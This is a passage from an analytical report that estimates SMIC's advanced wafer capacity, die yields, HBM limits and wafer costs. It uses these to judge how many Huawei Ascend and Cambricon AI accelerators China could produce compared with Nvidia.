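If SMIC's capacity grows steadily from 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 45,000 at the end of 2025, it could start about 293,000 wafers from May to December 2025. It could start another 190,000 from January to April 2026, as capacity rises to 50,000 a month. The total is 483,000 wafers over the 12 months, an average of 40,300 a month. If half go to AI chips, that is 20,100 a month, compared with 30,000 from halving the end-of-2026 capacity of 60,000.

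The table repeats the calculation for 2027, when Patel and colleagues expect capacity to reach 80,000. It also shows the result with Epoch AI's five-month delay.

| Year in which chips are finished | Year-end capacity × 12 | Wafers started in time, 8-month delay | Wafers started in time, 5-month delay | AI chips' half, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 720,000 | 483,000 | 545,000 | 20,100 to 22,700 |
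| 2027 | 960,000 | 693,000 | 745,000 | 28,900 to 31,100 |

The 2026 result depends much more on the AI share than on the choice of delay, which changes it by only about 13%. In the eight-month case, lowering the AI share from 50% to 30% gives 12,100 wafers a month, and raising it to 70% gives 28,200. These figures assume that SMIC fills all its advanced capacity. If those lines ran at the company's latest overall utilisation of 97.3%, the results would fall by about 3%.

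By contrast, under the low estimate of capacity, SMIC would start only 253,000 wafers in time for 2026's accelerators if it stayed at 20,000 a month throughout 2025 and then doubled its capacity steadily over 2026. Half of those wafers would average 10,600 a month, compared with 10,000 without any expansion, so doubling capacity during 2026 would add only about 6% to the wafers available for that year's chips. Most of the benefit would come in 2027, when half of the wafers started in time would average about 17,800 a month even if SMIC added no more capacity.

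## What published production estimates imply in wafers

Dividing a production figure by the number of good packages per wafer gives the number of wafers needed. If SMIC couldn't have supplied that many, the production figure, the yield or the capacity estimate is wrong. Estimates of Ascend production in 2025 imply at most about 10,000 wafer starts a month, and possibly far fewer, because TSMC had already made most of the dies Huawei needed. The best-documented forecast for 2026 implies about 6,000 to 10,000 a month.

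### Ascends made in 2025

The lowest estimate for 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, who told Congress in June that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Patel and colleagues put shipments at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and the rest 910Bs.

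Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 800,000, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI compared several outside estimates and largely followed Patel and colleagues on the 910C, who gave far more detail. It also lists the research firm Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 of each model and a Bloomberg report of about 300,000 910Cs. McGuire uses 400,000 910Cs as a middle case.

The table shows how many wafers SMIC would have needed if it had made every die.

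| Estimate for 2025 | 910Bs | 910Cs | Wafer starts a month at 20% die yield | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, if all were 910Cs | – | 200,000 | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| Bloomberg, 910Cs only | – | 300,000 | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| McGuire, middle case | – | 400,000 | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 7,300 | 3,600 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 9,700 | 4,900 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 10,100 | 5,100 |

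The number of wafers needed depends on the mix of accelerator models as well as the total. Bernstein's total is only 13% below Patel and colleagues', but it requires 28% fewer wafers because half of its accelerators have a single die. The wafer figures for 910Bs are probably a little high, since packages with fewer parts should have a higher assembly yield than the 75% assumed here.

At a 20% yield, SMIC could hardly have made all the dies for 805,000 Ascend accelerators. If a wafer takes eight months to become an accelerator, the accelerators finished in 2025 came mostly from wafers started when SMIC was running about 20,000 a month. The Ascends would have taken about 10,000 of those and 40 million phone processors another 12,400, for a total of about 22,400 a month. Either the yield was higher or many of the dies came from somewhere else.

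Kessler said that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Taken literally, that figure is much too low. With 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make the dies for 1.44 million 910Cs a year even at a 20% yield. Output would be limited to 200,000 only if the yield were below 3% or SMIC gave Ascend less than a seventh of its wafers.

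Kessler's figure makes more sense as a count of accelerators with SMIC logic and foreign memory. That would also explain how an official with access to intelligence could give a figure only a quarter the size of Patel and colleagues'. Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have been counting only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, but CXMT had barely begun making HBM, so the number of entirely Chinese 910Cs should have been close to zero.

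### The dies TSMC made

Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, usable in either the 910B or the 910C. Tom's Hardware reports that the analyst Lennart Heim also put the number at about 3 million. CSIS's figure of more than 2 million is lower but consistent with both. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputes other parts of CSIS's account but accepts that Huawei was stockpiling.

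The dies TSMC supplied could have covered almost everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, including about 50,000 910Cs. Together, these chips contain about 560,000 dies. The 805,000 accelerators from 2025 contain another 1.46 million. At a 75% packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 2.7 million good dies over the two years, slightly fewer than TSMC had supplied.

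So the shipment figures are compatible with SMIC having made no Ascend dies. McGuire suspects this is close to the truth. He points out that the 950 is less powerful than the 910C, which could mean that TSMC made most or all of the 910Bs and 910Cs and that SMIC struggles to make such chips in quantity. Notebookcheck reports that teardown specialists found TSMC logic in a 910C, but one chip isn't enough to tell how many others also contained it. CSIS's sources described SMIC's yield on these dies, which is hard to reconcile with SMIC having made none.

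A forecast by Patel and colleagues allows a rough estimate of SMIC's share. In September 2025 they expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. If Huawei used only TSMC dies in 2024, then used dies at its 2025 rate until the stock ran out around the end of May 2026, it would have needed about 2.75 million good dies over the 17 months from January 2025 and had 2.16 million from TSMC. SMIC would have supplied the remaining fifth, or about 420,000 dies a year, enough for roughly 160,000 910Cs. That is within Kessler's limit of 200,000 and would take only 2,200 wafer starts a month at a 20% yield. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it shows that the 200,000 and 805,000 figures could both be right.

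This assumes that the 2.9 million dies all worked. If that figure includes defective dies, and TSMC's yield was 48% (based on its 2020 defect density and a 666 mm² die), Huawei received only 1.4 million working dies. SMIC would then have had to make 1.3 million more over the two years, which would have taken about 3,400 wafer starts a month at a 20% yield.

Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through a company called Sophgo. If 2.9 million is the gross number of dies, they came from about 36,000 wafers at $13,800 each. If it is the number of good dies, they came from about 75,000 wafers at $6,600 each. TSMC's 7nm wafers usually cost something like $10,000, which is between the two, so the price doesn't settle which reading is right. Patel and colleagues describe the dies as usable, which favours reading 2.9 million as the number of good dies.

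### What SMIC made in 2025

Shipments don't show how many dies SMIC made, because Huawei lacked the memory to use them all. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" in 2025. If these are counts of accelerators, SMIC would make about 2.5 million good dies. McGuire instead reads the forecast as 1.5 million dies in total.

To make 2.5 million good dies, SMIC would need about 13,000 wafer starts a month at a 20% yield or 6,500 at 40%. For 1.5 million, it would need 7,800 or 3,900 at the same yields. These figures don't include packaging losses, since the forecast includes dies that might never be packaged.

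JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's part of the work takes six months, so dies completed in 2025 would have come from wafers started between July 2024 and June 2025. By Patel and colleagues' capacity figures, SMIC could start about 23,000 advanced wafers a month over that period. Subtracting 12,400 for phones leaves about 10,700 a month. That is enough for 2.5 million good dies at a 40% yield but not at 20%, and enough for McGuire's 1.5 million at either yield. Patel and colleagues also say that Ascend got a relatively low percentage of SMIC's capacity, which fits a 40% yield better than 20%.

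Another of their figures is consistent with both readings. They say that with unlimited memory, Huawei would have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025. About that many could come from 1.5 million sets of SMIC dies if a fifth failed in packaging, or from 1.5 million individual SMIC dies plus some from TSMC's stockpile.

McGuire also says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 completed accelerators for 2025. Patel and colleagues' article gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, so he may have applied the 2026 forecast to 2025. A wafer estimate based on his figure would be about a third of one based on the article's.

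If SMIC made 1.5 million good dies in 2025, Huawei would have started 2026 with about 1.7 million in storage, including those from TSMC. If SMIC made 2.5 million, Huawei would have had about 2.7 million. Either stock would be enough for all the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, without SMIC starting another wafer for them.

### Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies

Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a reprint of a September 2025 Bloomberg story, reports that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Unnamed people familiar with the plan expected about 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die accelerator that year. They put the 2025 total at up to 1 million dies.

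To make 1.6 million good 910-sized dies, SMIC would need about 8,300 wafer starts a month at a 20% die yield, or 4,200 at 40%. That die count exactly matches 600,000 two-die packages plus 100,000 four-die packages, so it may include only the dies in finished accelerators. If so, Huawei would need more good dies to cover packaging losses. At a 75% packaging yield, it would need 2.13 million, which raises the requirement to 11,100 wafer starts a month at a 20% die yield, or 5,600 at 40%.

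Bloomberg's sources also said that the totals include dies Huawei already had in inventory, so fewer new wafers would be needed. Every 100,000 good dies from inventory reduce the requirement by about 520 wafer starts a month at a 20% yield. The number of wafers SMIC would run can't be calculated from this plan because the size of that inventory is unknown.

The figure could also be lower if the four-die accelerator has only two compute dies. Bloomberg links the accelerator to the 950DT, which Huawei was also planning for late 2026, and Bloomberg's sources may have counted that chip's input-output dies along with its two compute dies. If only the compute dies need advanced silicon, at 400 mm² each, the plan would require about 8,700 wafer starts a month instead of 11,100, including packaging losses and assuming 0.24 defects per cm².

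Huawei's plan changed within six months. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported in March that Huawei intended to ship around 750,000 950PR chips that year. Bloomberg's two-product total doesn't include the 950PR. Since the 950PR doesn't need HBM, Huawei could add it without making fewer 910Cs.

### Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 is easier to convert because it specifies the accelerators and the source of their memory. Its median matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This agreement gives the forecast some support, although half of the forecast is Huawei's own reported target for the 950PR.

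The table gives the average monthly wafer starts for each model. The pessimistic column uses a 20% yield for the 910C and 0.40 defects per cm² for the 950s, in case SMIC's N+3 process is still immature.

| Accelerators finished in 2026 | Number | 0.24 defects per cm² | 0.14 | Pessimistic N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 5,800 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 1,300 | 900 | 2,500 |
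| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 10,400 | 5,900 | 14,200 |
| Total if all 910C dies come from storage | 1.5 million | 4,400 | 2,900 | 8,200 |

The 910Cs are less than a third of the accelerators, but they need more than half of the wafers at 0.24 defects per cm². They are also the most likely to use old dies. Making 430,000 of them takes about 1.15 million good dies after packaging losses. If SMIC made only enough dies in 2025 for the 200,000 accelerators in Kessler's estimate, about 750,000 good dies would be left at the end of that year, enough for 280,000 of the 910Cs. Making the other 150,000 from new wafers would add about 2,100 wafer starts a month at a 20% yield.

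Cambricon also has its chips made at SMIC, so China's total requirement is larger than Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates from Cambricon's annual report that the company sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, in 2025. Epoch also cites a Bloomberg report that Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 590s and newer 690s. If each of those 300,000 chips has one die as large as the 910B's and the yield is 20%, making them would take about 2,100 wafer starts a month, or about 4,200 with two dies per chip.

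### Claims about SMIC's full potential

Some published claims describe what SMIC could produce with more wafers or more memory. CSIS's figure of 400,000 910Cs a month from 50,000 wafers follows from its inputs if packaging losses are ignored, but that output would require 3.2 million memory stacks a month. China's entire stockpile of 13 million foreign stacks would last about four months at that rate, so the figure measures only logic capacity.

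20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million Ascend 910B dies, too few for the "millions of Ascend die per month" that Patel and colleagues claim from that many wafers. They would hold about 2.9 million of the smaller 950 dies, but 1.1 million of those would work at 0.24 defects per cm² and about 1.65 million at 0.14, so switching to the 950 wouldn't support the claim either.

In the same article, Patel and colleagues claim that SMIC could produce more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. A million good 910B dies take 62,500 wafers at a 20% yield and 31,250 at 40%. At 45,000 wafers a month, or 540,000 a year, that is 11.6% and 5.8% of annual capacity. The claim therefore holds only if they meant annual capacity and the yield is above about 23%. A single-digit percentage would be far too low for monthly capacity.

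Patel and colleagues also estimate that, with enough HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At a 20% yield, that would take 69,000 wafer starts a month, more than the 60,000 they expected SMIC to have by the end of the year. At a 40% yield, it would take about 35,000. If capacity grows as they expected and a wafer takes eight months to become an accelerator, SMIC could start an average of 40,300 wafers a month in time for 2026 production. Five million 910Cs would then require a die yield of about 35% if every advanced wafer went to Ascend, or 69% if half did. Huawei could make that many only if SMIC stopped making nearly everything else on those lines, or if Huawei had a very large stock of finished dies.

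### Which figures fit together

AI chips get 10,600 or 20,100 wafers a month in the two capacity cases for 2026. Each figure is half of the advanced wafers SMIC could start early enough in that case.

| Output and yield | Wafer starts a month | Fits 10,600? | Fits 20,100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's mix, 0.14 defects per cm² | 5,900 | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI's mix, 0.24 | 10,400 | Barely | Yes |
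| Epoch AI's mix, pessimistic N+3 | 14,200 | No | Yes |
| Epoch AI's mix, pessimistic N+3, stored 910C dies | 8,200 | Yes | Yes |
| Bloomberg's plan, 20% yield, no inventory | 11,100 | No | Yes |
| 5 million 910Cs, 40% yield | 34,700 | No | No |

Adding 2,100 wafers for Cambricon pushes Epoch AI's mix at 0.24 over the lower capacity limit, unless Huawei has a fair number of 910C dies in storage. At the higher capacity, SMIC would have about 7,600 wafers a month left over after meeting both companies' needs. It could be building up another stock of dies or giving AI chips less than half of its advanced capacity. Production figures don't show whether the yield is 20% or 40%, because so many dies may be in storage and memory limits the number of finished accelerators.

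Annual averages also understate how hard the 950 is to produce. RTHK reported that Huawei sent out samples of the 950PR in January 2026, with mass production due to begin in April and full shipments in the second half. If mass production meant starting wafers, an eight-month process would deliver the first accelerators in December. That would be much too late to reach 750,000 in 2026, so SMIC must have started most of the wafers earlier.

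Suppose Huawei ships all the 950PRs between July and December and all the 950DTs in the last quarter. With the same eight-month delay, SMIC would have to start the 950PR wafers between November 2025 and April 2026, and the 950DT wafers between February and April 2026. From February to April, it would have to start about 11,400 N+3 wafers a month in total at 0.24 defects per cm², 7,500 at 0.14, or 21,400 at 0.40.

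Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* confirms that the 950PR uses N+3, so older N+2 lines can't have produced it. Nikkei's total for China of under 20,000 advanced wafers a month, a defect density of 0.40 and Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million 950s can't all be right unless SMIC began much earlier or a wafer takes well under eight months. At a defect density of 0.24, the 950s alone would have used more than half of China's advanced wafers that spring, and Huawei's newest phone processors needed the same N+3 lines.

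## Wafer starts needed for frontier-scale compute, compared with SMIC's capacity

If the Ascend 950's dies have 0.24 defects per cm², SMIC could make the logic dies for a $10^{27}$-operation training run from about 32,000 wafers. A million H100-equivalents a year would take about 8,100 wafer starts a month, which is within most estimates of what SMIC can spare for AI chips. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 186,000 starts a month, roughly four times the highest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. China also lacks the memory to finish most of these accelerators.

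### Wafers for three targets

The table combines die size, die yield and a packaging yield of 75%. The training run needs a fixed number of chips, so its column gives a total number of wafers. The other two targets are amounts per year, so their columns give wafer starts per month.

| Accelerator | Defects per cm² | Good packages per wafer | $10^{27}$-operation run, total wafers | 1 million H100-equivalents a year, starts a month | Nvidia's 2026 output, starts a month |
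|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.24 | 6 | 69,000 | 17,400 | 400,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.14 | 12 | 34,000 | 8,700 | 200,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.40 | 10.8 | 61,000 | 15,200 | 350,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.24 | 20 | 32,000 | 8,100 | 186,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.14 | 31 | 21,000 | 5,300 | 123,000 |

For example, a million H100-equivalents is 1.98 million Ascend 950s. At 0.24 defects per cm², a wafer yields 20.4 of them, so making that many in a year takes about 97,000 wafers, or 8,100 a month.

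At the same defect density, the 950 needs fewer wafers than the 910C for every target, even though each chip is slower. But if SMIC's N+3 process has 0.40 defects per cm² and its older N+2 has 0.24, most of that advantage disappears. Making a million H100-equivalents with 950s would then take 15,200 wafer starts a month, 12% fewer than with 910Cs.

The training-run column assumes the chips do useful work at 35% of their peak speed, which is optimistic for Ascend. At 22.5% and 0.24 defects per cm², the run needs about 50,000 wafers of 950s or 107,000 of 910Cs. A lab that trains in 8-bit could halve the number of 950 wafers.

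A frontier lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. If it needs about as much compute as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, it would need 2.95 million 950s, or about 145,000 wafers. Compute needs are also growing quickly. The forum estimate of $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations for the largest run of 2028 implies about 650,000 wafers of 950s for that run alone. Huawei's faster Ascend 960 might not reduce the number of wafers by much.

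### Against SMIC's capacity

The low capacity figure used here is 20,000 wafers a month, the upper limit of Nikkei's early-2026 figure for all of China. The middle figure is 60,000, which Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026, and the high figure is 100,000, China's reported goal. If half the wafers go to AI chips, that is 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 a month.

The assumption that half of SMIC's advanced capacity goes to AI chips has some support. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* reports that Huawei has secured 43% of that capacity in 2026 and Cambricon 11%, for a total of 54%. But if Huawei's 43% includes phone processors, the AI share is much smaller. At a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month, Huawei would have about 19,400. If it made 40 million phone processors a year, about 7,000 of those monthly wafers would be left for Ascend. With Cambricon's 5,000, the two companies' AI chips would use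 27% of the total capacity.

Cambricon's 11% share would be 2,200 wafers a month at the low capacity figure and about 5,000 if capacity is 45,000 wafers a month. Its plan for 300,000 large accelerators needs about 2,100 wafers a month if each accelerator has one die, or 4,200 if each has two. The share is therefore plausible at either capacity and doesn't help to choose between them.

The next table shows how many months it would take to start enough wafers for each target, using 950s at 0.24 defects per cm².

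| Target | Wafers needed | At 10,000 a month | At 30,000 | At 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$-operation run | 32,000 | 3.2 months | 1.1 months | 0.6 months |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 97,000 | 9.7 months | 3.2 months | 1.9 months |
| Colossus 2 | 145,000 | 14 months | 4.8 months | 2.9 months |
| Nvidia's 2026 output | 2.2 million | 19 years | 6.2 years | 3.7 years |

Every figure would be about 1.9 times as large at 0.40 defects per cm², and a little over twice as large with 910Cs at a 20% die yield. Even under the low capacity estimate, a year of wafers would therefore be enough for the training run, whichever chip and defect density applies. Under that estimate, SMIC could make a million H100-equivalents a year only if the 950's die yield is at least 31%. Matching Nvidia's output would take more wafers than any of the capacity estimates allows.

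Whether SMIC can reach 31% on N+3 is disputed. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 won't be viable for data-centre AI chips because of the newness of the process, the limits of DUV lithography, and the much larger size of AI dies compared with phone dies. TechInsights thinks China might continue with the process anyway, out of national pride. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei was already producing the 950PR in volume at the beginning of 2026, using N+3 dies about half the maximum size. In another analysis, from May 2026, TechInsights itself suggested that smaller dies could give Chinese designers reasonable yields.

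A more specific yield estimate would favour the pessimists. In an article about Kirin phone processors, Asia Times quotes chip engineers who thought SMIC might reach yields of 50% at 7nm and 30% to 40% at 5nm. If the 5nm yield is for a phone chip of about 140 mm², only 3% to 7% of the 950's dies would work, a million H100-equivalents a year would take between 42,000 and 96,000 wafer starts a month, and TechInsights would be right. But the engineers spoke before SMIC had shipped any 5nm-class phone chips, and yields normally improve once a factory has made a product in volume.

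A 31% yield on the 950 implies 0.29 defects per cm², and at that density about 66% of Kirin 9030 dies should work. A credible report of the phone chip's yield would therefore be better evidence of the 950's yield than another anonymous figure for "SMIC's 5nm yield".

### If SMIC made only 950s

The calculation also works in reverse, from wafers to computing power. The table's figures assume that SMIC used every advanced wafer for 950s and had unlimited packaging and memory. The percentages are relative to Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

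| Wafers a month | 950s a year at 0.24 | H100-equivalents at 0.40 | At 0.24 | At 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.9 million | 1.3 million (6%) | 2.5 million (11%) | 3.8 million (16%) |
| 60,000 | 14.7 million | 3.9 million (17%) | 7.4 million (32%) | 11.3 million (49%) |
| 100,000 | 24.5 million | 6.6 million (29%) | 12.4 million (54%) | 18.8 million (82%) |

If AI chips got half of the wafers, every figure would halve. This assumption is more realistic, because using all of the wafers for AI chips would leave Huawei with no new phone processors.

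There is another reason the 100,000 row probably overstates what China could produce. SMIC can't process that many wafers in its two advanced Shanghai fabs, so other fabs would have to make some of them. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. A licence should shorten the learning period, but a new fab's first wafers would still yield fewer good dies.

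Patel and colleagues similarly calculated that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, which is roughly right. At 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make 8.6 million good 910-sized dies a year at a 20% yield or 17.3 million at 40%. The same wafers would supply only 3.2 to 6.5 million finished 910Cs.

Even with better yields, the present factories couldn't match Nvidia's output. Morgan Stanley expects the 910B's yield to reach 70% by 2027, according to Zafar. That yield implies about 0.05 defects per cm², half the density implied for TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, and looks very optimistic for a foundry without EUV. A wafer would then supply about 43 of the 950s, and matching Nvidia's 2026 output would still take 88,000 wafer starts a month.

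Even if every die and every package worked, a wafer would supply at most 71.5 of the 950s. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would then take 53,000 wafer starts a month, more than SMIC's total advanced capacity at the end of 2025 on almost every estimate. This result follows from the wafer size, die size and chip speed, and doesn't depend on an estimate of yield. By 2028, Nvidia's output should be about four times as large.

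### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time from a middle case, which assumes 30,000 advanced wafers a month, half of them for AI chips, with all of those chips being 950s, 0.24 defects per cm², and a 75% packaging yield. In the middle case, SMIC would supply logic for 1.86 million H100-equivalents a year. The table ranks the inputs by the ratio of the highest result to the lowest.

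| Input | Range | H100-equivalents a year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die size, with 800 mm² of logic per chip | One 800 mm² die to four of 200 mm² | 0.64 to 3.2 million | 5.0 |
| Defect density | 0.40 to 0.14 per cm² | 0.98 to 2.8 million | 2.9 |
| Share of capacity for AI chips | 30% to 70% | 1.1 to 2.6 million | 2.3 |
| Total advanced capacity | 20,000 to 45,000 a month | 1.2 to 2.8 million | 2.3 |
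| Packaging yield | 70% to 80% | 1.7 to 2.0 million | 1.1 |

Die size has the largest effect, but Huawei chooses it and outsiders can measure it by taking a chip apart. The 950's 400 mm² is still an estimate, so a teardown would be valuable. The gain from four 200 mm² dies is also smaller in practice than the table suggests, because more dies mean more joints that can fail, and data moves more slowly between dies than within one.

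Defect density is the largest unknown about the factory itself, and published comparisons with TSMC don't narrow it much. The Financial Times reported that SMIC's 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. This ratio can't be converted into a defect density because the report doesn't identify the chip. If it was a 910-sized die, TSMC's defect density in 2020 implies a TSMC yield of about 48%, so SMIC's would be below 16%. If it was a phone chip, on which TSMC's yield was over 90%, SMIC's would be about 30% or less, and a process with that yield on phone chips would make almost no working 910Bs.

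SMIC's total capacity and the share of it used for AI chips matter about equally, but they are uncertain for different reasons. Total capacity is uncertain because SMIC does not disclose how many working machines it has. The AI share is uncertain because the Chinese government could change it within months by telling Huawei to make fewer phones.

Packaging yield matters least, but leaving it out is a larger error than choosing the wrong value. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind Patel and colleagues' article, says that TSMC's 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those accelerators contain exactly 2.9 million dies, so its count allows for no packaging losses. At a 75% packaging yield, that count overstates the number of finished accelerators by a third.

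Because errors in several inputs multiply, the estimate of how much logic SMIC supplies ranges from enough for about 370,000 H100-equivalents a year, with the last four inputs all at their unfavourable ends, to enough for 6.3 million, with all four at their favourable ends. Even the high figure is only 27% of Nvidia's 2026 output. The low figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million 950s, equal to about 540,000 H100s. Their dies have to come from new N+3 wafers, since TSMC never made any for Huawei to stockpile.

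### Adding the memory limit

At a 75% packaging yield, Huawei needs 5.3 HBM stacks for every working 950DT. The table shows how many memory wafers this would take if 40% of the DRAM on each wafer ended up in working stacks. The last column compares that number with Huawei's projected share of domestic HBM, which is 7,500 memory wafers a month in 2026, 25,700 in 2027 and 45,400 in 2028.

| Target, in 950DTs | HBM stacks | Memory wafers a month for a year | First year with enough domestic HBM |
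|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$-operation run | 3.5 million | 11,100 | 2027 |
| 1 million H100-equivalents a year | 10.6 million | 33,300 | 2028 |
| Nvidia's 2026 output | 243 million | 766,000 | None through 2028 |

Memory supply constrains the training run least. Even at a memory yield of 25%, the run would take 17,800 memory wafers a month, which Huawei could get in 2027. On Morgan Stanley's lower forecast, China will have HBM for about 800,000 accelerators in 2027 across all its designers, and the run would use more than four fifths of them. A government could arrange that, but it would leave very little HBM for the other designers and their customers.

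Huawei may already have made enough accelerators for such a run, but it has sold them to many customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 600,000 910Cs in 2025 and could make another 430,000 in 2026 with stockpiled foreign memory. That totals 1.03 million, and the run needs 643,000 even at 22.5% of peak speed. Huawei's own largest known site has only about 105,000. Bringing six times as many together and keeping them working together for 100 days would be much harder than making the wafers.

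A million H100-equivalents a year is less certain. At a 25% memory yield, it would take 53,000 memory wafers a month, more than Huawei's projected share even in 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach 880,000 in 2026, but only with foreign memory and the 950PR. The 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects from domestic HBM equal only about 120,000 H100s. Even the least favourable logic case above would supply three times that many.

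Memory would be a bigger obstacle than logic to matching Nvidia's output in China. Even at SK Hynix's yield of about 70%, the 243 million memory stacks would take roughly 440,000 wafers a month. CXMT's entire DRAM capacity is about 350,000 wafers a month, and it also has to supply China's phones, computers and servers.

In the reverse calculation, using 20,000 wafers a month for 950DTs would take 26 million HBM stacks a year, twice China's stockpile of foreign stacks. Huawei could turn that many wafers into finished chips only if it made mostly 950PRs.

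Ordinary memory probably wouldn't prevent that. According to Ahmad and Wagner, CXMT's current process stores about 0.3 gibibits per mm², so a wafer holds roughly 2,500 GB after edge losses. Assuming 80% of it works, each wafer supplies about 2,000 GB, enough for 15 or 16 of the 950PRs at 128 GB each. At 20,000 logic wafers a month, SMIC could supply 4.9 million 950PRs a year, which would need about 26,000 DRAM wafers a month, or 7% of CXMT's capacity. Huawei's custom memory may be less dense, but CXMT could make considerably more wafers.

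So the reverse case survives the memory limit for chips that process prompts, but not for chips that suit training.

### What poor yield costs

SMIC doesn't publish prices for its advanced wafers, but they can be roughly estimated from TSMC's. People at Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 7nm and 5nm, according to Tom's Hardware and Asia Times. CSET calculated TSMC's 2020 prices at $9,346 for a 7nm wafer and $16,988 for a 5nm one. At that premium, a SMIC wafer would cost about $13,100 to $14,000 at 7nm and $23,800 to $25,500 at 5nm.

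The premium is not well established. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) also reports it and claims that SMIC's yield is a third of TSMC's, but it relays another outlet's report and may well be repeating the same original sources. It also says that Huawei would use the 5nm process for the 910C, but SMIC makes that chip on N+2.

SMIC's accounts suggest that $13,500 per wafer is somewhat high. At that price, 20,000 advanced wafers a month would have brought in $3.2 billion in 2025. SMIC's revenue from all phone and computer chips that year was at most $3.5 billion, including many simple parts made on old processes. Prices have probably risen since. James reports that SMIC told customers in August 2026 to expect "fairer pricing", and CFi.CN's *中芯国际产能满载叠加汽车AI需求崛起* (2026) cites analysts who attribute part of SMIC's strong third quarter to price rises.

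The table shows the cost of producing a million H100-equivalents in a year, assuming every wafer costs $13,500. The last column gives the extra cost compared with production at the same wafer price and TSMC's 2020 defect density of about 0.11 per cm².

| Accelerator | Defects per cm² | Wafers a year | Wafer bill | Wafer cost per accelerator | Extra cost from poor yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
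| Ascend 910C | 0.24 | 208,000 | $2.8 billion | $2,250 | $1.6 billion |
| Ascend 910C | 0.14 | 104,000 | $1.4 billion | $1,130 | $0.2 billion |
| Ascend 950 | 0.40 | 183,000 | $2.5 billion | $1,250 | $1.7 billion |
| Ascend 950 | 0.24 | 97,000 | $1.3 billion | $660 | $0.5 billion |
| Ascend 950 | 0.14 | 64,000 | $0.9 billion | $440 | $0.1 billion |

N+3 is much closer in density to TSMC's 7nm generation than to its 5nm generation, so the 7nm price seems the fairer starting point for the 950. If SMIC charges the 5nm price instead, the 950's costs rise by about 80%.

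Even then, wafers are a small part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. Its logic wafers cost about 3% of that at 0.24 defects per cm², and about 11% at 0.40 defects per cm² and the 5nm wafer price. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley put Huawei's cost for a 910C at 110,000 yuan (about $15,000) in 2025. At a 20% die yield, wafers account for about 15% of that cost. Huawei could therefore tolerate yields that would make cheap chips unprofitable, as long as Chinese customers have few alternatives. This weakens TechInsights' prediction of commercial failure, since memory and packaging add more to the cost than bad dies do.

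SMIC has also continued to make money while producing advanced wafers. In early 2024 its gross margin fell from about 21% to under 14%. An analyst quoted in Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker* linked the fall to the expense of multipatterning, though SMIC's executives mostly attributed it to depreciation of new equipment. By the third quarter of 2026 the margin was 29.9%, according to CFi.CN. These figures cover the whole company, so profits on older chips could be offsetting losses on the advanced ones.

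A national programme on Nvidia's scale would cost far more. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output with 950s at 0.24 defects per cm² would require about $30 billion of wafers a year, including $12 billion for extra wafers needed because of poor yield. Using 910Cs at a 20% yield would raise the total to $65 billion.

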